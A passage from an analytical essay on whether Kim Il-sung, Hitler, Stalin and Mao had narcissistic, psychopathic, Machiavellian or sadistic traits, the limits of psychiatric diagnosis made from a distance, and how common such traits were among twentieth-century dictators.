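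Kim's invented life story and his personality cult are both evidence for narcissism. North Korea named its first university after him in 1946, when he was 34, and marked his 60th birthday with a bronze statue some 20 metres high. But the Soviet army started the cult. Its officers presented him to a crowd in Pyongyang in October 1945 as a national hero, and wrote his speech. Tertitskiy's title reflects how much Kim owed to chance and to Soviet backing. Because foreigners had installed him, Kim needed a heroic past more than most rulers did, whether or not he was vain.

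Others also had reasons to flatter Kim Il-sung. Hwang Jang-yop, the party's former chief ideologist, defected to South Korea in 1997 and is the most senior North Korean ever to do so. He blamed Kim Jong-il for taking the cult to extremes to secure his place as his father's heir. Still, Kim Il-sung could have restrained the cult at any time in the more than 45 years he lived with it, and he purged the party colleagues who objected to it in 1956.

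### The purges after August 1956

The 1956 affair is also the best evidence of Kim's Machiavellianism. Two groups in the leadership, Koreans from the Soviet Union and Koreans who had spent the war with Mao's forces, planned to criticise him at a meeting of the Central Committee on 30 August. Kim learned of the plan and packed the meeting with supporters, who shouted the critics down. Several critics fled to China and others lost their posts. In September, Moscow and Beijing sent Anastas Mikoyan and Peng Dehuai, whom Mao later dismissed, to make Kim take the critics back. Kim agreed and promised to publish the decision in full, but printed only a short summary. He waited until his two patrons were busy elsewhere, and from 1957 he removed nearly everyone connected with the opposition, some of whom were shot.

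Kim had already purged the southern communists. Their leader, Pak Hon-yong, was foreign minister until Kim had him arrested in 1953. Kim later had him condemned to death as an American spy. In 1967 he purged another group, which had supported him in 1956. Abroad he played the Soviet Union off against China, and in July 1961 he signed defence treaties with both within a week.

Diplomats' reports are particularly useful for this period because diplomats were writing for their own governments and had no need to flatter Kim. But the reports partly reflect his enemies' view, because some of his opponents visited the Soviet embassy in the summer of 1956 to complain about him. Self-defense is a rival explanation for the purges, since two foreign powers really were interfering in Kim's party. It would explain why he fought back, but not why he went on purging people long after the danger had passed.

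### Hereditary punishment and the camps

The purges soon spread beyond the leadership. According to Soviet embassy papers cited by Lankov, the authorities exposed about 100,000 "hostile and reactionary elements" in less than a year between 1958 and 1959. Officials sorted the whole population into loyal, wavering and hostile classes, largely by what people's fathers and grandfathers had done, and banished many families they classed as hostile to the mountains.

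Kim's government also sent whole families to prison camps. Kang Chol-hwan, who later escaped to South Korea, was nine when the police sent him to the Yodok camp in 1977 because of accusations against his grandfather, and he spent ten years there. Former guards attribute the practice to a 1972 instruction from Kim that the seed of class enemies must be wiped out for three generations. No one outside North Korea has produced the original order, but Kim had been in power for decades and almost certainly knew about the policy.

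The camps are evidence that Kim was extremely callous, but not that he enjoyed the suffering. Imprisoning a man's children makes other fathers obey and leaves no one to avenge him. Ali Lameda, a Venezuelan communist and poet who had gone to Pyongyang to translate Kim's works into Spanish, spent most of the years from 1967 to 1974 in prison. In the account that Amnesty International published in 1979, he described how his jailers used hunger as a means of control, which also suggests that the cruelty had a purpose.

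Defectors sometimes get things wrong or change their stories. Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known camp survivor, admitted in 2015 that parts of his account were inaccurate, including where and when some events took place. But the evidence for the camps doesn't depend on his account. A United Nations commission took testimony from hundreds of witnesses, compared it with satellite images, and concluded in 2014 that hundreds of thousands of prisoners had died in the camps over five decades.

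The prisoners and guards did not know Kim personally, so their testimony is limited evidence of his personality, just as the Iraqis' ratings were limited evidence of Saddam Hussein's.

### Kim's charm

People who met Kim often liked him. Jimmy Carter, who negotiated with him in June 1994, a few weeks before Kim died, found him alert, intelligent and friendly. Norodom Sihanouk of Cambodia considered Kim one of his truest friends. After Sihanouk lost his throne, Kim gave him a palace near Pyongyang and later North Korean bodyguards. Hwang described Kim as more considerate than his son.

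Charm is hard to use as evidence, because superficial charm is an item on the psychopathy checklist. A two-day visitor might not be able to tell a warm man from a skilful psychopath. Hwang knew Kim for much longer, but he had helped write Kim's official ideology and may have preferred to think that Kim's son had ruined his father's work.

Kim's loyalty to his old guerrilla comrades is better evidence of his character. Suh's biography says Kim filled the leadership with men who had fought beside him in Manchuria, and many of them kept high office until they died. He did purge a few in the late 1960s, and because their careers depended on him, they were safe to promote. But Stalin had friends and in-laws shot who were no danger to him, and Kim isn't known to have done anything similar. When Kim chose his son as heir, he pushed aside his own younger brother, another possible successor, but let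 him live and later brought him back to Pyongyang.

There is almost no evidence about whether Kim was sadistic. No credible witness describes him watching torture, asking for details of it or laughing at a victim, but this is only weak evidence that he didn't. Many of the stories about Stalin's evenings came out because Khrushchev and others were free to tell them after his death, and Li published his memoir of Mao in America. Kim's son and then his grandson succeeded him, and their right to rule depends on his reputation. Anyone in North Korea who told such a story would risk their own life and their family's.

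The ratings below mean the same as those for Hitler and Stalin. "Too little evidence" means there is no good testimony or document for or against the trait.

| Trait | Mao | Kim Il-sung |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | **Strong.** He boasted of outdoing an emperor and revived a disastrous policy after a colleague criticised it, though he also used his cult as a political weapon. | **Mixed.** He accepted an enormous cult and a false life story, but the Soviet army began the cult and his son enlarged it. |
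| Psychopathy | **Mixed.** His doctor describes a man without feeling and his policies fit, but the doctor reconstructed much from memory, and there are signs of some attachment. | **Weak.** Hereditary punishment and the camps were extremely callous, but he was loyal to many old comrades, and little is known about his private feelings. |
| Machiavellianism | **Strong.** He let Liu Shaoqi walk into a trap and repeatedly used allies before turning on them. | **Strong.** Foreign archives show him giving way in 1956, breaking his promises and then removing his opponents group by group. |
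| Sadism | **Weak.** His 1927 report relishes the landlords' humiliation, but the stories about torture rest largely on sources that nobody can check. | **Too little evidence.** No credible witness describes him enjoying pain, but hardly anyone who might have seen it has been free to speak. |

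## How far can a diagnosis made from a distance be trusted?

The judgements of Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Kim are all inferences about a man's character from what he did and what other people said about him. Such inferences can be wrong even when the facts are right. The most basic error is to count a ruler's crimes as symptoms and then use the diagnosis to explain the same crimes.

### Killing as a symptom

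A historian who fills in the psychopathy checklist, the PCL-R, for Stalin can give each item 0, 1 or 2 points. Based on the Great Terror alone, she could give him 2 points each for callousness, lack of remorse, failure to accept responsibility (he later let his police chief take the blame) and "criminal versatility", which means a record of many kinds of crime. Those 8 points are more than a quarter of the usual cutoff of 30. If she then explains the Terror by saying that Stalin was a psychopath, her explanation is partly circular, because she used the Terror to diagnose him.

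The Hitler study has the same problem, because Coolidge and colleagues predicted high antisocial and sadistic scores from Hitler's "callous disregard for human life". John Mayer's criteria for a dangerous leader are the clearest example, because they include genocide.

A circular diagnosis can still be true. A man who has hundreds of thousands of people shot and shows no regret is callous in any ordinary sense of the word, and anyone who knew what Stalin did in 1937 had good reason to fear him in 1950. But the diagnosis can't explain the killings it was based on. Psychologists have had the same argument about ordinary offenders. In 2010 Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke argued that crime is a possible result of psychopathy and shouldn't count as part of it. Robert Hare, who developed the checklist, replied that antisocial behaviour belongs to the concept.

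Leaving out the killings and scoring everything else would avoid this problem, but the evidence would be much weaker. Stalin's orders are documented, while his behaviour at home is known mostly from family stories. When his son Yakov shot himself and survived, Stalin is supposed to have sneered that he couldn't even shoot straight. The remark would be good evidence of callousness unrelated to the Terror, but the story comes from Stalin's daughter Svetlana, who was a small child at the time.

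### Hindsight and shared sources

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, then asked them all how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who thought they knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

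The historians who rated Hitler had a harder task of the same kind, because they had to describe him as he was before 1933. Their highest average on any of the 38 scales was 81, for dangerousness. Hitler's actions by then could have justified a high score. He had led an armed coup in 1923, and in August 1932 he publicly supported five stormtroopers whom a court had condemned to death for murdering a labourer. But Coolidge and his co-authors comment on the score by saying that Hitler "ended up being a dangerous person", which nobody could have known in 1932.

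Opinions from before the worst crimes avoid this problem, but they aren't always better. David Lloyd George, the former British prime minister, met Hitler in 1936 and compared him to George Washington. The psychiatrist Carl Jung watched Hitler and Mussolini together in Berlin in the late 1930s. He found Mussolini warm and energetic, while Hitler never laughed and inspired only fear. Jung's impression of Hitler now looks perceptive, but his impression of Mussolini seems less so, because Mussolini had recently ordered his army to use poison gas in Ethiopia.

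Many of the later witnesses are unreliable. In the University of Aberdeen's *Analysis of Hitler's DNA offers contextual clues*, the historian Thomas Weber says that most sources on how Hitler became an extremist are unreliable claims, either from Nazi propaganda or from associates who published after 1945. The propagandists wanted to glorify him, and many of the associates wanted to excuse themselves. The disputed stories about Hitler's film, Stalin's banquet and Mao's bedside manner all came from people with similar motives.

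A bad source can also mislead several assessors at once. Langer and Murray both used Hermann Rauschning's book of conversations with Hitler, and so did leading biographers for decades afterwards. In the 1980s the Swiss researcher Wolfgang Hänel showed that Rauschning had invented most of the conversations, and Kershaw later refused to cite the book. But historians who learned about Hitler from the older biographies may have kept their impression of him long after they stopped trusting Rauschning.

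Averaging ratings from more historians doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose each historian's rating is typically off by 10 points, and half of the variance in these errors comes from books they have all read. If the errors were independent, averaging five ratings would reduce the typical error to about 4.5 points. With the shared half, it falls only to about 7.7, and adding more historians could never bring it below about 7.

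Cultural differences cause another kind of shared error. In *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*, Dekleva points out that psychologists developed many of their tests on white Western men, and that norms for other cultures may not exist. The Bolsheviks, for example, admired hardness. Stalin's adopted name comes from the Russian word for steel, and Molotov's from the word for hammer. Compared with American adults of the 1990s, most of the Soviet leadership would probably look cold and suspicious, so a high score for Stalin might partly reflect traits he shared with other Soviet leaders. A better comparison would be with other Bolsheviks who lived through the same civil war, but nobody has norms for them.

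### One man, many diagnoses

Psychiatrists and historians have proposed very different illnesses for Hitler. Murray thought Hitler had all the classic symptoms of schizophrenia but, with many qualifications, placed his overall personality in the normal range. The five historians' ratings for schizophrenia range from 54 to 77, with a cutoff of 70. Three of them rated him above 70 for borderline personality disorder, and the other two gave him 50 and 56.

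The study's highest average score for any clinical disorder was 76, for post-traumatic stress disorder, a result the researchers had not predicted. They connect it with the gas attack of 1918 and service on the Russian front, but Hitler served in Belgium and France. They also concede that the scale may measure general maladjustment.

The psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi is convinced that Hitler had manic depression, now called bipolar disorder. In DW's *What DNA analysis really reveals about Hitler's health* (2025), he cites Hitler's talkativeness, high energy, low need for sleep and inflated self-esteem, and says that daily amphetamine injections made him less stable from 1937. Other writers don't think Hitler was mentally ill. The historian A. J. P. Taylor considered him a fanatic but otherwise a fairly conventional statesman. Fritz Redlich, a psychiatrist who published a long medical biography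 in 1998, thought that Hitler had paranoid delusions, but that most of his mind worked well enough and he knew what he was doing and did it with pride. In 2009 the physician Hans-Joachim Neumann and the historian Henrik Eberle examined his medical records and concluded that he was not mentally ill.

Some of these diagnoses are compatible, since a person can have both post-traumatic stress and a borderline personality. But Hitler can't have had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and no mental illness. The diagnoses conflict partly because the same behaviour fits several labels. A man who talks at his guests until two in the morning may be manic or narcissistic, or he may be used to making speeches and have guests who aren't free to leave.

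Psychiatric categories have also changed. *Ludwig van Beethoven*, a psychiatric study of the composer, warns that diagnoses of historical figures often reveal more about the author and his time than about the subject. Langer, a psychoanalyst writing in 1943, found hysteria in Hitler. He couldn't have diagnosed borderline personality disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, because the American diagnostic manual didn't include them until 1980, in the same edition that dropped hysteria as a category.

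The assessors disagree much less about the dark traits than about mental illness. Langer, Murray, Fromm and all five historians thought Hitler's self-importance was well above average. The contradictory psychiatric diagnoses are therefore a stronger reason to distrust claims that he was psychotic than the claim that he was a narcissist.

### Hitler's DNA

In November 2025 a British television documentary presented evidence about Hitler that doesn't depend on witnesses. An American officer had cut a piece of bloodstained fabric from the sofa on which Hitler shot himself, and a team led by the geneticist Turi King sequenced DNA from the blood. Hunt reports in *Researchers say they verified and sequenced Hitler’s DNA* that the Y chromosome matched that of a male-line relative of Hitler.

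The team calculated polygenic scores for several psychiatric conditions. Thousands of common genetic variants each change the risk of a condition such as schizophrenia very slightly. For each variant, a researcher counts how many copies a person has (0, 1 or 2) and multiplies the count by a weight, which comes from earlier comparisons of patients with other people. The score is the sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

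where x is the number of copies and w the weight.

Researchers at Aarhus University reported that Hitler's scores for autism, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were all in the top 1%. None of the 37,000 Danes in the comparison group scored as high on all three. But only about 5% of Danes with scores like his have been diagnosed with one of these conditions, so a diagnosis based on such scores alone would be wrong about 19 times in 20.

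Polygenic scores predict poorly because they capture only part of the inherited risk, and upbringing, illness and chance also matter. Even a complete genome wouldn't be enough for a diagnosis, since the identical twin of someone with schizophrenia has practically the same DNA but usually doesn't develop it. The scores are useful for comparing large groups, where individual differences average out, but Ditte Demontis, who led the Aarhus team, says they can't diagnose Hitler.

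Outside geneticists had further doubts. The team had not published its data or methods when the documentary came out, so Pontus Skoglund of the Francis Crick Institute in London said that nobody could assess the claims. His colleague Tom Booth thought the DNA added little anyway, because historians already have so many records of how Hitler behaved. DW reports that the documentary also found a genetic tendency towards antisocial behaviour. Booth's objection applies especially well to that finding, since a weak predictor of bad behaviour is of no use when we already know what Hitler did.

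Weber warns that there is no "dictator gene" and that psychopathology can't be the main explanation for Hitler. Yet he also says that Hitler's feelings of being different and inadequate fit "his likely psychopathology", even though a 5% chance of a diagnosis is too low to call it likely.

The team's other finding is firmer. Hitler had a mutation in a single gene, PROK2, that can cause Kallmann syndrome, a hormonal disorder that delays or prevents puberty. A prison doctor recorded in 1924 that Hitler had an undescended testicle, which is consistent with the syndrome. The historian Alex Kay thinks the syndrome might explain Hitler's lack of close relationships. If so, their absence is weaker evidence of psychopathy than it seemed, though the syndrome's effects vary a good deal between people.

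### The Nuremberg inkblots

Hitler died before any psychologist could examine him, but the Allies captured many of his ministers and generals. In 1945 and 1946, the American psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the Nuremberg defendants the Rorschach test. The examiner shows ten inkblots, asks what each might be, and then asks what prompted the answer. He scores the use of shape, colour and detail as well as what the person sees. Albert Speer called the second card "a butterfly" and refused to elaborate.

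Kelley knew the test well but spoke no German, while Gilbert spoke German but had no experience with the test. The lecture *Anatomy of Malice* (Dimsdale, 2013) describes how differently they felt about the prisoners. Kelley became close to Hermann Göring and carried letters to Göring's wife, and Göring wept when Kelley went home. Gilbert, who came from an Austrian Jewish family, loathed the Nazis.

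Gilbert and Kelley both considered the defendants sane, but they agreed on little else. Gilbert decided the defendants were narcissistic psychopaths. Kelley thought that strong, self-centred people without much conscience, like Göring, could be found in any country "behind big desks deciding big affairs".

In 1975 Florence Miale and Michael Selzer published an analysis of Gilbert's records, knowing whose they were, and concluded that the defendants were much alike and all psychopathic. Discover gives the example of Rudolf Hess, who described one card as insect parts with spots of blood and the mask of a savage. Miale and Selzer took this as a sign of violent emotion cut off from reality. But Dimsdale quotes Hess describing the same card as two men talking about a crime. The examiners gave the test more than once, so Hess may have answered differently on different days.

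Molly Harrower, a leading authority on the Rorschach, suspected that Miale and Selzer had found what they expected to find. In 1947 she had invited ten experts to analyse the war criminals' records, and all had declined. In 1976 she persuaded ten experts to look at records from the war criminals, Unitarian ministers and psychiatric patients without telling them which were which.

She first asked the experts to sort the records in whatever way made most sense. They sorted by how well each person seemed to function, so healthy-looking Nazis ended up with healthy-looking ministers, and none of the experts put the Nazis together. Then she arranged the records by group and offered a list of possible identities. The experts thought the Nazis might be members of the clergy, a cross-section of the middle class, or superior adults in prominent positions. They took the ministers for prominent adults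 too, and their guesses for the psychiatric patients included political assassins and clergy.

In *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals*, Zillmer later rescored the records of the leaders sentenced to death or life imprisonment, using a standardised scoring system and computer interpretation, which rely much less on the examiner's judgement. No single disorder fitted the group. In a 1995 book, Zillmer, Harrower and two colleagues reported that the only striking similarity among the 21 defendants was their intelligence, since 17 of them had IQs at or above the 95th percentile. The book also covered more than 200 records from ordinary German soldiers and Danish collaborators. These men differed from the leaders in education, occupation and social class, but not in psychopathology.

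The blind test is strong evidence against Miale and Selzer's method, because experts who didn't know the names couldn't detect the savagery. It is much weaker evidence that the defendants weren't psychopaths. Psychologists still dispute the Rorschach's validity, and in 2010 James Wood and colleagues pooled studies of offenders and found that nearly all its scores failed to distinguish psychopaths from other prisoners. Harrower's experts might also have failed with 21 diagnosed psychopaths. None of the defendants had been the dictator, and they were in solitary confinement and expecting to hang, which could change anybody's answers.

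### The Goldwater Rule

Kelley and Gilbert both examined Göring in person and disagreed about him, which complicates the best-known objection to diagnosis from a distance, that the psychiatrist has not examined the subject. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. About 2,400 answered, and nearly half of them called him unfit, some with elaborate diagnoses. Hanlon (2018), in *Goldwater Rule is re-visited*, notes that none of those who replied had examined him. Goldwater sued for libel and won.

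In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) adopted what is now called the Goldwater Rule, which forbids psychiatrists to give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. Kroll and Pouncey (2016), in *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*, explain that the APA wants to protect psychiatry's credibility and stop doctors from using diagnoses as political weapons. The rule also protects people from a damaging label they can't easily disprove, and spares patients with the same diagnosis from being compared to an unpopular politician.

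Psychiatrists still often assess people they haven't interviewed. Kroll and Pouncey mention expert witnesses, insurers and biographers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that the APA doesn't object to profiles for the CIA, and that a forensic psychiatrist may testify about a defendant who refuses to talk, even if the testimony helps send him to prison. If the method is good enough for a court, it is hard to argue that it is too unreliable for a magazine. Psychiatrists also disagree about what the rule covers. According to Martin-Joy's *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (2017), Ghaemi rejects a broad reading because it would ban serious psychological history as well as gossip. For a dictator who died decades ago, accuracy is the main concern, since consent and libel mostly no longer matter.

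Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017) argue in *The Goldwater Rule* that the rule is wrong to assume an accurate diagnosis requires an interview. Unstructured interviews have questionable validity, and psychologists have good evidence for two alternatives, reports from people who know the subject and records of what he has done in life. Interviews are especially weak for assessing dark traits because a manipulative person can mislead the interviewer. Friends, relatives and colleagues have seen him when he wasn't trying to make an impression. Lilienfeld told Emory University (2017) that a direct examination is often unnecessary if one collects other valid sources.

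In a reply to two commentators, Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2018) still advise psychologists to refrain from diagnosing politicians in most cases. They make an exception for some experts, who may have a duty to inform the public, with suitable caveats.

The argument for diagnosing leaders from a distance applies less well to dictators than to presidents, because it depends on informants who can speak freely. A president's former aides, rivals and relatives can all talk to reporters, but a dictator's closest associates may be dead, frightened or implicated in his crimes. His long career leaves plenty of records, though, so his conduct is often better evidence than informants' accounts.

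### How accurate are informants?

In 2002 David Klonsky, Thomas Oltmanns and Eric Turkheimer reviewed 17 studies that compared people's own reports of personality disorder with reports from people who knew them. The correlations ranged from .18 to .80 (about 3% to 64% shared variance), with a median of about .36.

These figures measure only agreement, and a low correlation may mean that the self-report is wrong, since a narcissist is a poor judge of his own arrogance. In a 1998 study of female students, also by Oltmanns and Turkheimer, self-reports correlated with peers' reports at no more than .30, while agreement among the peers ranged from .48 to .89. The peers may have noticed things that the women missed or denied, or they may have repeated a shared reputation. Later work with military recruits somewhat favours the first explanation, because adding peers' ratings to self-reports improved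 predictions of who would leave the service early.

Even fairly accurate ratings exaggerate extreme cases. Hitler's average narcissism rating was 77, which is 27 points above the population mean. If ratings correlate with the true trait at .80, the best estimate of his true score is 50 + .80 × 27, or about 72. If the correlation is .36, the estimate is about 60. This calculation treats him as someone picked at random from the general population. If dictators are more narcissistic than other people on average, the estimate should be higher.

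The nearest comparison for rulers is a study of American presidents. Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer asked more than a hundred biographers and other experts to fill in personality inventories describing each president in the five years before he took office. The presidents' scores for openness to experience correlated at about .3 with separate ratings of their historical greatness. In 2013 Ashley Watts and colleagues used the same data and found that presidents who scored higher for grandiose narcissism were more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress.

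Historians' ratings of presidents correlate modestly with outcomes outside the questionnaire. A correlation of .3 accounts for only about 9% of the variance, and hindsight probably inflates it. An expert who knows that Lincoln was a great president may rate him as more open-minded for that reason. Presidents are also easier to rate than dictators because a free press and an opposition watched them. The studies of dictators have far fewer raters in total and no outside outcome to check the ratings against.

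### Which traits can be judged from afar?

Machiavellianism is the easiest of the four traits to judge, because it is mostly a matter of conduct. A historian can compare what a ruler promised an ally with what he ordered the same month, and may find confirmation of the deceit in the ally's own archive. Kim Il-sung's broken promises of 1956 are a good example. It is harder to decide how much deceit is unusual for a politician, so a rater should compare the ruler with his rivals. Stalin looks exceptional even beside Zinoviev and Kamenev, who were also schemers.

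Narcissism is a close second among the traits that can be judged from a distance. Dictators display their grandiosity in public and usually leave millions of words about themselves. But a need for admiration is harder to see than a claim to greatness, and statues and titles may be party policy. The best evidence is therefore private or against the ruler's interests, such as the praise Stalin added to his own biography by hand, or Mao's revival of a failing programme after Peng criticised it.

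Psychopathy is considerably harder to diagnose from a distance. Orders and death lists prove that a ruler was willing to have people killed, but they don't show whether he felt guilty afterwards, and circular reasoning is most tempting here. A ruler's impulsiveness and his treatment of friends do leave evidence separate from the killings. For Hitler and Stalin that evidence is mixed, so it doesn't support a confident diagnosis of psychopathy in either man.

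Sadism is the hardest of these traits to judge because it depends on what a person enjoys, and nearly every cruel act by a dictator also has a practical use. Good evidence would be cruelty that served no purpose, together with a private letter or several independent witnesses showing that he enjoyed it. Few people are present to see his reaction, and a ruler who enjoys torture may hide it even from them. Any count of sadistic dictators will therefore depend heavily on which dictators' servants and ministers outlived them and felt free to talk.

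## What share of twentieth-century dictators had these traits?

Of the several hundred dictators of the twentieth century, writers have studied men like Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung mainly because so many people died under them. An estimate of how common dark traits were among dictators would probably be too high if it were based on these four, since dictators with so many deaths under their rule are more likely to have had such traits. A sound estimate would need a random sample of dictators, all scored by raters on the same questionnaire, and nobody seems to have done such a study.

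*A scoping review of research literature* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 English-language studies of dark traits in politicians published since 2002. Half were about the United States alone, and nearly half reported on the same recent American president. None sampled dictators as a group. Only five measured sadism, and three of those were the questionnaire studies of Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il.

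Haviland and colleagues (2004) came closest to studying a broad sample of rulers. They compared personality profiles of 42 national leaders, past and present, with experts' description of a typical psychopath. The profiles of the 13 "controversial" leaders had an average correlation of 0.21 with that description, a weak resemblance, compared with –0.14 for the 29 respected leaders. The controversial leaders were not necessarily dictators, and their bad reputations may have influenced their profiles.

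In democracies, researchers can ask politicians about their own traits. More than 1,600 candidates in German state elections filled in a short questionnaire on dark traits, and on average they reported moderate levels. Members of Stalin's Politburo would probably not have agreed to answer one.

### How many dictators were there?

A dictator here is a ruler whom neither free elections nor independent courts can remove. This includes rulers who answer to a party or a junta as well as those who answer to nobody. No standard list covers the whole century, but two datasets give a rough idea of how many dictators there were.

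The political scientists Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza compiled Archigos, a dataset of more than 3,000 national leaders since 1875 that records how each gained and lost power. It doesn't separate dictators from democratic leaders. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz counted 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million inhabitants, but one regime can have many rulers. The Soviet Union counts as a single regime from 1917 to 1991, although Lenin, Stalin, Khrushchev, Brezhnev and several others led it.

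If each of the 280 regimes had two rulers on average, there were 560 dictators. That figure includes some who took power after 2000, and it leaves out the rulers of very small countries and everyone who fell before 1946, including Hitler and Mussolini. About 500 is a reasonable estimate for the century. The true number could be between 300 and 1,000, depending mostly on whether it includes absolute monarchs and officers who held power for a few weeks.

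### Ludwig's 1,941 rulers

The psychiatrist Arnold Ludwig's *King of the Mountain* (2002) is the most ambitious attempt to study rulers as a population. It covers all 1,941 people who ruled a recognised country in the twentieth century, with a closer study of 377 whose private lives were well documented. Ludwig said in a television interview about the book (C-SPAN, *King of the Mountain*, 2002) that the work took about 18 years and that he read more than 1,200 biographies.

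That makes the 377 a better sample than a handful of famous tyrants, but not a random one. Biographers prefer rulers who lasted a long time or did something dramatic, so a cautious general who governed for three years and retired is less likely to be included. The 1,941 also include democratic leaders, so that figure overstates the number of dictators.

Ludwig sorted rulers into six types: monarchs, tyrants, visionaries, authoritarians, transitional leaders and democrats. Tyrants, such as François Duvalier of Haiti and Saddam Hussein, ruled mainly for power and its perks. Authoritarians, such as Juan Perón of Argentina, believed in law and order and weren't in office chiefly for their own gain. Visionaries wanted to remake their country according to an idea, and Ludwig's examples included Stalin and Mao. The interviewer, Brian Lamb, wrote the names of other visionaries in his copy of Ludwig's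 book, among them Hitler, Mussolini and Pol Pot, but also Sukarno of Indonesia and Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey.

A search for dark traits only among Ludwig's tyrants would therefore miss the men responsible for most of the killing. His types describe what rulers wanted to do with power, and a ruler with a vision can be extremely dangerous. Newell (2016), quoted in The Psychologist, describes a modern form of tyranny in which a leader commits mass murder to bring about a selfless and communal future. But being one of Ludwig's visionaries doesn't indicate a dark personality. They include Atatürk, whom Althaus and Baumann list among autocrats who seem to have had more benevolent traits than Hitler, Mao and Stalin.

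The opening chapter of Arnold Ludwig's *King of the Mountain* reports high rates of alcoholism, drug use, depression, mania and paranoia among certain kinds of rulers. According to *Arnold M. Ludwig*, a page of quotations from his books, he considered paranoia common in all these rulers, especially tyrants and visionaries. But none of these conditions is a dark trait. People with depression or alcoholism may still be kind, and a dictator may have good reason to suspect his generals of plotting. Rates of paranoia therefore can't be used to estimate rates of psychopathy or sadism.

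Ludwig came closest to measuring narcissism when he studied what made rulers great, defining greatness as achievement rather than moral goodness. According to Lamb's notes, Ludwig's seven "pillars" of greatness include vanity, dominance and a "wary unease". On Ludwig's greatness scale, Atatürk scored 31 points, Mao and Franklin Roosevelt 30, and Stalin 29. If vanity is common among successful rulers of every kind, finding it in a dictator is less informative than it seems.

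### Elected strongmen

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) is the largest comparison of autocratic leaders with other politicians. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. An average of about six experts rated each candidate, scoring two statements per trait from 0 to 4, such as that the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive". Nai and Toros classified 14 of the candidates as autocrats, based on how observers commonly described them. All 14 were on the political right and had won a central position in government or parliament.

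The 14 scored higher than the other 143 candidates on all three traits of the dark triad. Nai and Toros expressed the gaps as Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations. But they calculated it with a shortcut, 2t/√df, where t is the result of the significance test and df its degrees of freedom. This shortcut assumes two groups of about the same size. With groups as unequal as 14 and 143, the appropriate formula is

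d = t × √(1/14 + 1/143)

which gives much larger gaps. For psychopathy, where t is 4.20, d rises from 0.67 to 1.18.

| | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 14 strongmen | 3.05 | 3.39 | 2.83 |
| Average of the 143 others | 2.15 | 2.77 | 2.18 |
| Average of the 59 others on the right | 2.55 | 2.99 | 2.45 |
| Published gap with all others (d) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
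| Corrected gap with all others (d) | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Corrected gap with others on the right (d) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 1.18 means that about 88% of strongmen are more psychopathic than the average ordinary candidate.

The raters' own politics may explain part of this. On average, the experts placed themselves slightly left of centre, and they may have rated politicians they disliked more harshly. The article's best check for this possible bias is the comparison with other right-wing candidates. It reduces the raw gap in psychopathy from 0.90 points to 0.50, so nearly half of the gap is associated with being right-wing. The remaining differences in psychopathy and narcissism are statistically significant, while the one in Machiavellianism narrowly misses the usual threshold.

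This check can't remove all the bias, because a left-leaning scholar may tolerate an ordinary conservative and detest a strongman. Nai and Toros answer that other work by Nai and Maier suggests the experts' bias is modest, that students rated selected politicians much as the experts did, and that the ratings often matched newspaper descriptions. But experts and students read the same newspapers, so their agreement may reflect a shared public image. The trait ratings were also correlated. A single dimension, running from the dark traits to agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, accounted for 53% of the variation. This may reflect a real pattern of personality, or the experts may have formed one good or bad impression of each politician and rated every trait to match.

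Elected strongmen are also a poor stand-in for dictators. Nai and Toros left out countries without competitive elections, so their sample has no one like Kim Il-sung, and it has no left-wing autocrats. These leaders had to appeal to voters, while many dictators only had to win over a party committee or a few colonels. They could also lose power in ways that Stalin could not, and three of the 14 had resigned after scandals or protests by the time the article appeared. This selection could bias the results in either direction. Voters may like a swagger that a party committee would distrust, but people who take power by force may be more callous than those who campaign for it.

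### Counting the named dictators

Althaus and Baumann name ten dictators who, they write, clearly exhibited elevated malevolent traits: Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong-il, Duvalier, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot. If there were 500 dictators, these ten were 2% of them. The share would be about 3% if there were 300 and 1% if there were 1,000. Eight of the ten were in power after 1946, and they led seven of the 280 regimes, a similar share of 2.5%.

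Two percent is a minimum, assuming that all ten belong on the list. It counts the other 490 dictators as lacking these traits, although nobody has examined most of them. Althaus and Baumann write "among many others" after the ten names. From this count alone, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to nearly 100%. The minimum is about the same as the rate of a single dark trait in the general population, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that dictators were ordinary people.

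The share changes a great deal if some dictators count for more than others. A person living under a dictator cares about his own ruler rather than the average of 500 men, most of whom governed small countries or fell quickly. The ten held power for about 21 years each. If the average dictator lasted eight years, which is only a guess, the ten account for about 5% of all years of dictatorial rule. According to Lamb's notes, Ludwig found that rulers who fought wars or killed their own people to enforce their programmes stayed in office far longer than others, so the dictators whom people remember as malevolent probably had long reigns.

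Population makes an even bigger difference. In 1950 Mao ruled about 550 million people, Stalin 180 million and Kim Il-sung 10 million. Together they ruled about two thirds of the people living under dictators, who numbered very roughly 1.1 billion. By 1980 Mao and Stalin were dead, and the named dictators still in power were Kim, Ceaușescu and Saddam. They ruled about 50 million of the well over two billion people then living under dictatorships, or around 2%. The share therefore depends almost entirely on who rules China and the Soviet Union.

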